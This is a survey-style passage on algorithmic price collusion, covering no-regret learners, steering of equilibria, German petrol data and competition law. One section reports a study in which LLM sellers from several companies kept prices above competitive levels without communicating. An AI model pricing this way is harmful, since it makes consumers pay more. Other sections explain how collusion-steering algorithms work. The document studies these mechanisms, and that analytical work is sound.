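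The proof has two steps. First, against uniformly random prices, the learner can charge 1/2 and win about half the time, so its best price is never close to zero. The second firm therefore makes some profit whenever its random price is lower than the learner's. Second, if the second firm's average profit is c, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned money by always charging c/2, and since it has no regret, it must earn at least about that much.

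The proof guarantees only tiny shares, around 1% of the monopoly profit for the second firm and far less for the learner. The shares in the numerical results are much larger. When the second firm uses the best fixed distribution, customers pay about 0.74 on average, or 2/e. A calculation with continuous prices gives the same figure. Suppose the second firm chooses prices between v and 1 so that the chance of its price exceeding p is v/p. The learner then earns p × v/p = v at every price in that range, and a small adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the most profitable. The second firm wins whenever its own price is lower and earns v × ln(1/v), which is highest at v = 1/e, where each firm earns about 0.37.

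Neither firm has a reason to switch programs if the learner satisfies a stricter condition called no swap regret, which is close to the internal regret described earlier. Each program is then approximately a best reply to the other among all possible algorithms. This undermines the usual view, shared by Harrington and by Calvano and colleagues, that high prices come either from punishment or from a failure to optimise.

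The same paper proves that prices become competitive if both firms use mean-based no-regret algorithms, so here the mismatch between the algorithms keeps prices high. The mechanism resembles Xu's in that one program is fixed and the other adapts to it. The second firm's strategy is hard to use in practice because the firm must keep randomising over a wide range of prices without adjusting to what it sees. The result also holds in a logit market if customers are sensitive enough to price differences, but customers in that version cannot choose not to buy, an option that limits how far prices can rise in the standard market.

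### Language models from different companies

Language models used as sellers have different habits before any learning. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested how different models behave when they compete with one another. Four sellers competed in the standard logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were small and ran at their lowest reasoning setting: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a table of the last 20 rounds and its own two short notes from the previous round. The sellers could not communicate and did not know the demand formula.

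Lee tested four models in markets of four sellers, using 11 combinations: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with a seller on each model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured outcomes over the last 50 rounds. The table gives the average Δ of sellers using the row's model when the other two sellers use the column's model. Where the row and column are the same, all four sellers use that model.

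| | Others use Gemini | Others use Claude | Others use DeepSeek | Others use GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because their average price, 2.62, was so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers competed. Prices never settled in all-GPT markets. They settled in only 11 of the 100 markets with at least one GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 markets without one.

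Gemini tends to raise the market's price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and then came down. After about 30 rounds, both models nearly stopped changing their prices, and when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. Prices therefore tend to stay where the early cuts left them, which is higher if Gemini is present. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers averaged 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek about 22% more profit.

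Lee interprets this as price leadership, in which the firm that keeps its price high loses sales to followers that price just below it. Lee ranks the models by earnings, from highest to lowest, as DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT, and this order holds in all six two-model markets. Lee writes that the order also holds in the market with one seller of each model, but there Claude's Δ of 0.16 is higher than DeepSeek's 0.12.

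However, a seller that earns less than its followers may still have chosen the best model. Gemini is the most profitable choice if the others use Claude, DeepSeek or GPT, and Claude is the most profitable if they use Gemini. If two pairs of sellers chose their models as a game, the equilibrium would be one pair on Gemini and the other on Claude, which is also the most collusive market in the study, with an overall Δ of 0.92. This equilibrium is only an inference from Lee's averages, and some of the gaps between them are smaller than the uncertainty around them.

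The same caution applies to the claim that mixing models raises or lowers collusion. Across all runs, mixed markets had a Δ of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differs reliably from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test. The market with all four models comes closest, with a Δ of 0.02 and half its runs near the competitive price, and it does differ reliably on a second test. Lee also cites a 2026 study of two-seller quantity competition by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The ranking of particular models will date quickly, and the finding most likely to last is that one program that keeps changing its price can stop a whole market from settling.

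### Petrol stations in Germany

All of this evidence comes from simulations. The main field evidence comes from the German petrol market, where Assad and co-authors found that margins rose when both local rivals adopted pricing software. Lee notes that margins did not rise when only one had.

That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely forecasts demand better, because a single adopter should then have gained too. It suggests that the rise depends on how two programs respond to each other. It also seems to conflict with Xu's model, in which the first adoption already raises prices. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu's rival follows the learner's price mechanically, which a station manager may not do. Another is that Q-learning is too slow for the stations' software to be learning from scratch as the simulated programs do.

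The study does not show what kind of algorithm was responsible. Xu points out that it covers every type of automated pricing software, including both learning algorithms and fixed rules. Two stations would count as joint adopters whether they used programs from the same vendor or different programs. The evidence therefore shows that joint adoption can come with higher margins in a real market, but it does not show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or whether they had to be alike for margins to rise.

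### Which differences break collusion

Prices fall most reliably when differences between the algorithms stop a program from seeing or predicting what its rival does. To keep prices high, learners without memory need simultaneous price changes, and learners with memory need to see the rival's current price. Pairing a program with a new rival removes most of the extra profit until the two have adapted to each other. Free choice of strategy lowered prices when costs were unequal in the only study that has tested this.

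A difference in roles mostly determines who profits. If one program leads and the other follows closely, prices can stay near the monopoly level while the follower earns more, as with Xu's undercutting rule and with DeepSeek paired with Gemini. The leading firm may still prefer its position to the competitive outcome.

The results conflict most on whether one sophisticated firm is enough to raise margins. Xu's model and the theorem on collusion without threats both imply that it can be, but the German data show no rise in margins from a single adopter. Both theories make the strong assumption that the rival never changes its behaviour, so the German result deserves more weight for real markets.

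## Steering learners to a chosen equilibrium

A firm may want a particular equilibrium as well as a high average price, such as one in which both firms charge 1.925, punish deviations, and return to that price after an accidental one. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis argued in 2018 that coordinating on a price is hard and, in den Boer and colleagues' summary, that algorithms cannot overcome the difficulty. Schwalbe made a similar point in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), against legal scholars who thought algorithmic collusion exceptionally easy. Computer scientists who study cooperation between algorithms, and economists who run laboratory markets, had found it neither quick nor inevitable.

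The repeated game has many collusive equilibria, so a firm cannot work out alone which one to play. If it plays Win-Stay-Lose-Shift against a rival's Grim Trigger, it can earn less than under competition. People solve this problem by talking, as in the experiments by Vespa and colleagues.

Simulations show that pricing algorithms can coordinate, but a firm needs more than an ordinary Q-learner to reach a chosen equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' learners reached a profit gain Δ of 0.85 without communicating, but only about 1.4% of their runs ended with both firms steadily charging the grid price nearest the monopoly price. A firm that wanted that outcome would almost never have got it. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, adds that the simulated markets are simple enough to avoid many of the problems that machine learning practitioners face.

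### Algorithms that can read each other's rules

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, models firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a time. Competitors may discover these algorithms, and firms can then revise them. Salcedo concludes that, within certain parameter ranges, every equilibrium brings long-run joint profits close to those of a monopolist. Levine, in *Efficiently breaking the folk theorem by reliably communicating long term commitments*, likewise finds that the long-run outcome must be collusive if firms can reliably communicate or infer each other's algorithms.

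Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, show how this works with two prices. A rule sets a firm's price based on its rival's current price, so there are four possible rules: always charge the high price, always charge the low price, match the rival, or do the opposite. The firms revise their rules at different times, and each sees the other's current rule when it revises.

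If the rival always charges the low price, the revising firm can earn at most the competitive profit for now, but it can choose the matching rule. When the rival next revises, it faces a firm that will match a high price, so it chooses matching too, and both firms charge the monopoly price. If the rival instead always charges the high price, the revising firm undercuts it, the rival responds with matching, and both firms again end up charging the monopoly price.

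This path is the only equilibrium if firms revise their rules rarely enough. Lamba and Zhuk prove a sufficient condition in terms of β, the weight a firm puts on profits after the next revision. With the standard two-price profits, β must be below about 0.10. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that means revising the algorithm about once in 175 years or less often. In one example with other profits, their computations still give only the monopoly outcome at β = 0.4, or one revision in 30 years. A firm that revises five times a year has a β of about 0.99, where the folk theorem applies again and a wide range of outcomes is possible.

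Lamba and Zhuk find many of those extra equilibria unrealistic, because each firm must expect the other to follow a long, irregular sequence of rules. They therefore focus on equilibria in which a firm's revision depends only on its rival's current rule. In these, both firms earn more than the competitive profit and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more, even when revisions are frequent. The other firm may earn much less. Readable rules thus make collusion likely but do not determine how the firms divide the gains.

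Inferring a rival's rule is also harder than the two-price example suggests. On the standard 15-price grid, a rule with one period of memory has 225 entries, one for each pair of last-period prices, and a rival sees only the entries for pairs that occur. If both firms keep charging 1.78, each observes only one entry of the other's rule.

### One firm that reacts faster

A firm may be able to steer its rival even if the rival reads nothing. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), only one firm has an algorithm. It can change the firm's price within a period while the rival's price stays fixed, and the firm commits to it for many periods. The rival maximises only its current profit, so it could never collude in the usual sense.

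The two-price game shows the mechanism. Suppose firm 2 sets its price once a week. Firm 1's algorithm starts each week at 1.925 and drops to 1.473 if firm 2 has undercut. If the algorithm reacts with a share α of the week left, undercutting earns firm 2

(1 − α) × 0.3679 + α × 0.2229

If α is above 0.21, this is less than the 0.3375 from charging the high price, so the algorithm has about five and a half days to react. If firm 2 can undercut with any price, α must be above about 0.35, which leaves four and a half days. The first threshold equals the discount factor required for Grim Trigger, because a quick reaction deters a short-sighted rival in the same way that future punishment deters a patient one.

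Firm 1 also has to bind itself. Once firm 2 has fixed its price at 1.925 for the week, firm 1 could earn about 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66. If firm 2 expected that cut, it would not charge 1.925. Brown and MacKay therefore require both speed and commitment, although the commitment can be imperfect.

With both advantages, the faster firm can earn more than its share of the collusive profit, and consumers can be worse off than under collusion. The method even works on a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and moves its price in whichever direction earns more. The algorithm cuts its price whenever the rival does, so the rival's cuts win few customers and it raises its price instead.

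This theory bears on the German petrol data, where margins did not rise when only one seller adopted a pricing algorithm. That study does not report whether the lone adopters had committed to a rule that punishes undercutting. Brown and MacKay also cite Byrne and co-authors, who found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices. They studied a petrol market where a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing and reacting to rivals' prices. A firm can therefore plausibly steer a market alone, but only if it reprices faster than its rivals and keeps to its rule.

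### Algorithms written to look for joint profit

A programmer can also write the goal into the algorithm. Janusz Meylahn and Arnoud den Boer did this in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* for firms that do not know how demand depends on price. Their algorithm builds on the Kiefer–Wolfowitz method, which tries slightly different prices, estimates from the results which direction increases revenue, and moves the price a small step that way.

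If both firms run the algorithm, prices provably converge to the pair that maximises joint revenue when that pair is profitable for both, and to a competitive equilibrium otherwise. If the rival instead uses one of a certain class of ordinary pricing strategies, the algorithm converges to a best reply to the price the rival settles on. A firm therefore risks little by adopting the algorithm first, since it still prices sensibly against a rival that does not cooperate.

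The algorithm has only one collusive target, which can be a problem when the firms differ. If one firm's costs are much lower, as in the unequal logit market described earlier, maximising joint profit can leave the other firm worse off than under competition. A rule like this one, applied to profit, would then fall back to competition, even though other prices would earn both firms more than competition does.

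Meylahn and den Boer write that collusion is easier when firms share demand information, explicitly or implicitly, and when they use the same algorithm. Both help because an algorithm that climbs toward the highest joint revenue needs some information about how its price affects the rival. The coordination problem that Kühn and Tadelis describe remains, but the firms now have to choose the same software, which is easier than choosing the same equilibrium among many.

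### Learners that explore less when profits are high

A learning rule can also favour good equilibria without a target price, by making a firm experiment less when it is doing well, so that learners leave poor equilibria quickly and stay in good ones. Some earlier rules of this kind select the outcome with the highest total payoff. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove a result for games in which firms react to past play, including the repeated pricing game.

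Their learners differ from Q-learners because each holds an explicit belief about its rival's strategy: for every state, a probability for each price the rival might charge. Play proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs, each with four steps:

1. Each firm plays a near-best reply to its belief for the whole epoch and records what it sees. The reply is "near-best" because the firm chooses every price with some probability, and better prices with higher probability.
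2. At the end of the epoch, each firm tests, with a fixed probability, whether the record fits its belief.
3. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted profit the firm expects under its belief, and f is an increasing function chosen by the designer.
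4. Each firm calculates its near-best reply to the belief it now holds.

Because ξ is below 1, a higher profit in the exponent makes exploration less likely. Suppose f converts V to profit per period, by multiplying it by 1 − δ. With ξ = 0.01, a firm at All-Defect explores with probability 0.01^0.2229, or about 0.36. A firm at Win-Stay-Lose-Shift explores with probability 0.01^0.3375, or about 0.21. The collusive equilibrium therefore lasts longer. Making ξ smaller widens the difference:

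| ξ | Exploration at All-Defect | Exploration at Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.046 | 0.0094 | 4.9 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000035 | 0.00000018 | 196 |

The first row shows the direction of the effect but not the theorem's conclusion. If both firms test after every epoch, one of them explores after about 1.7 epochs on average at All-Defect and 2.6 at Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Finding an equilibrium again takes much longer. If each firm drew its belief at random from the 16 simple strategies, only 3 of the 256 possible pairs would be equilibria, so the firms would reach one about once in 85 attempts. At ξ = 0.01 the learners would spend most of their time outside any equilibrium. The theorem describes what happens as ξ shrinks toward zero, when equilibria last long enough that the learners spend most of their time in them, mainly in the better ones.

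The same calculation gives Grim Trigger an exploration rate of 0.21, since it also earns 0.3375 per period when nobody errs. Because this profit is the same for both collusive equilibria, a firm that prefers one punishment to the other cannot use this rule to choose between them.

### Why the least satisfied firm decides

One firm exploring is enough to end an equilibrium. A firm that draws a new belief changes its own pricing, so its rival's belief no longer fits and fails the test. If the exploring firm's new belief doesn't fit the rival's pricing either, both firms draw at random and can end up with any pair of beliefs. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends on the firm most likely to explore, which is the one with the lowest f(V).

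Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which both beliefs fit and the lowest f(V) among the firms is as high as possible. If all firms use the same f, the learners select the approximate equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm.

A firm can exploit this by lowering its own learner's f. In the two-price game with a long enough memory, one equilibrium gives firm 1 an average of 0.228 and firm 2 an average of 0.353, while steady cooperation gives both 0.3375. If both firms use the same f, the learners select steady cooperation because its lowest value of f is higher. If firm 2's designer halves its f, the values for firms 1 and 2 become 0.3375 and 0.169 under steady cooperation, and 0.228 and 0.176 in the unequal equilibrium. The lowest value is now higher in the unequal equilibrium, so the learners select it, which benefits firm 2. If firm 1's designer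 also halves its f, the advantage disappears.

This is the most direct answer to how to choose an equilibrium, but the conditions are demanding. Each firm must know its own profit function and how the state changes to calculate best replies. Its observations must be informative enough to distinguish one rival strategy from another. The test must also be wrong far less often than firms explore. In the example with ξ = 0.01, the error rate must be below about one in 3,000, which requires long epochs.

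Both firms also have to hold their strategies fixed over the same epochs. With memory, the opening rounds of the game occur only once, so Wang and Wu assume that the firms can restart the game repeatedly within an epoch to test beliefs about those rounds. They acknowledge these requirements and the need for model information, and that the method scales poorly as memory grows. Two firms could meet these conditions much more easily in a shared simulation than in a live market.

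### Quantity setting and the role of symmetry

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to Cournot competition between firms that see each other's output with some noise. They assume that some set of outputs gives every firm a higher profit than the stage game's Nash equilibrium does. Firms produce those outputs until a signal shows a deviation, then produce the Nash quantities for a fixed number of rounds and return to cooperation. The punishment works if a deviating firm loses more profit from it than it gained by deviating.

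In Martin and colleagues' quantity market, the price is 91 minus total output. Suppose both firms have a cost of 19 per unit. Under competition, each produces 24 and earns 576. If each produces 18 instead, each earns 648. A firm that deviates from 18 does best by producing 27, which earns it 729, a gain of 81. One round of punishment at the competitive output costs that firm only 72, so it doesn't deter the deviation. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor δ is above about 0.67 and the firms observe output without error.

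Such equilibria exist and give the worst-off firm more profit than competition does, so the rule never selects permanent competition. The theorem requires enough patience, memory and accuracy, and suitable settings for the learners. Longer memory cannot lower the worst-off firm's selected profit, measured under its own beliefs, because a firm can ignore the extra rounds and use any strategy available with a shorter memory.

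The result is much stronger when the firms are identical and equal outputs maximise joint profit, because profits can then come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. The rule raises the lowest profit, and the highest equal profit the firms can earn is half the monopoly profit, so raising the lowest profit as far as possible also maximises joint profit.

They diverge when costs differ. With costs of 10 and 28, the best outcome for the worst-off firm is roughly the equal split described earlier, which leaves the low-cost firm much worse off than it would be under competition. Patient firms can sustain this outcome because the low-cost firm could earn only 324 if its rival produced the maximum of 45 units.

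Wang and Wu's collusion index would still be about 0.65 here, because it compares the lowest profit with the lowest competitive profit. So their finding that collusion is inevitable does not mean every firm gains. An efficient firm should not adopt this rule with the same f as a weaker rival.

### What learners can hold and what they select

Wang and Wu's theorem identifies the equilibrium a process favours, but other results show which equilibria learning can sustain at all. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend their finite-memory folk theorem to ordinary Q-learners that react to past prices. For any equilibrium in that theorem, if both Q-tables start close enough to the correct tables for that equilibrium, and the learning rates are small and keep falling, the probability that the learners never leave it can be made as close to 1 as desired.

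The theorem does not cover learners that start elsewhere, so it does not solve the coordination problem. In the two-price game at δ = 0.95, the smallest gap between the two prices' estimates under Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is 0.0785. To be sure of ranking the prices correctly from the start, a designer must set every estimate within about 0.039 of its correct value, which is an error of about 0.6% on values near 6.7. Calvano and colleagues' usual starting estimates rank the two prices in the wrong order.

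A designer can choose any of these equilibria by setting the right starting values, but only with control of both tables, because the rival's table also has to start near the same equilibrium.

According to Wang and Wu, Cartea and co-authors characterise the profits that firms can learn in repeated potential games through smooth fictitious play, a slightly randomised version of fictitious play. The standard logit market is generally not a potential game, so the result does not directly apply to most of the simulations.

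### When matching algorithms suggest an agreement

Most of these routes require the firms to share a rule for revising algorithms, a program, a timetable of epochs or a pair of starting tables. For this reason, den Boer and colleagues argue that the standard experiments, with their matching algorithms, settings, price grids and start dates, assume something close to an explicit cartel agreement.

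The price grid supports them best. The experimenters calculate its endpoints from the competitive and monopoly prices, which depend on demand parameters that the firms are assumed not to know. To build this grid separately, two firms would each need a good estimate of demand and would have to use it in the same way.

Firms can also end up with the same settings without any agreement, by buying the same product from one vendor or leaving the same default values unchanged. Carissimo (2025) finds that supracompetitive prices survive only if someone sets the algorithms' parameters jointly. When firms set them competitively, prices end up close to competitive levels. A platform that distributes pricing software to its sellers can set the parameters jointly, and Carissimo points to the platform's conflict of interest. Brown and MacKay add that a platform could soften competition by letting some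 sellers reprice faster and commit to a rule, without coordinating their prices.

Other evidence weakens the claim that matching is necessary. In Luo and colleagues' study, equal firms could collude with separately trained strategies, although they chose those strategies from a common menu. In Brown and MacKay's model, one firm raises prices without any matching.

Den Boer and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to read the standard simulations as evidence that firms will collude by accident. It works less well as a test for real markets, where firms may use the same software for innocent reasons and different software can still support high prices.

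### Where competition law draws the line

Economists use "coordination" for any arrangement that makes strategies fit together. The narrower question in competition law is whether the firms agreed. Bichler and colleagues quote the OECD's distinction between explicit collusion, which rests on an agreement, and tacit collusion, in which each firm decides independently but recognises that its profit depends on its rivals. They describe tacit collusion without communication as legal in most jurisdictions.

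Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Harrington (2018) concludes that firms do not violate it when their pricing algorithms learn to collude without human intervention, and looks for a way to make such collusion unlawful. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, proposes a reading of existing law under which courts could treat algorithmic tacit collusion as a tacit agreement and order firms to avoid such algorithms without controlling prices.

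Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt on their own to the prices they see rivals charge.

Both provisions require at least two parties. A firm that raises prices on its own by reacting faster has agreed with nobody, so neither provision covers it. Firms that agree to synchronise their epochs or exchange starting tables in order to raise prices have formed an ordinary cartel, whatever the software then does. British online poster retailers formed such a cartel and used simple pricing algorithms to carry out their agreement on Amazon.

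The legal status of an algorithm that is written to collude but adopted by a firm on its own is less clear. Meylahn and den Boer describe theirs as working within competition law, while the later paper by den Boer and colleagues lists software "coded with collusive intent" among the cases authorities should suspect.

Software that competitors share has produced the most litigation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Eturas (2016) on travel agencies that used the same booking system, whose operator had announced a cap on discounts. It held that agencies that knew of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. In August 2025, a US federal appeals court ruled in a case about Las Vegas hotels that competitors did not restrain trade merely by separately licensing the same pricing software. Plaintiffs therefore look for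 evidence that firms adopted the software together.

Harrington (2024) proposes a price test for whether firms coordinate their adoption of a third party's algorithm. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinate, and should not depend on that number if they adopt independently. The rise in German petrol margins after joint adoption looks like the pattern expected under coordination. But the test assumes that the adopters share one developer's algorithm, and those stations may have used different ones.
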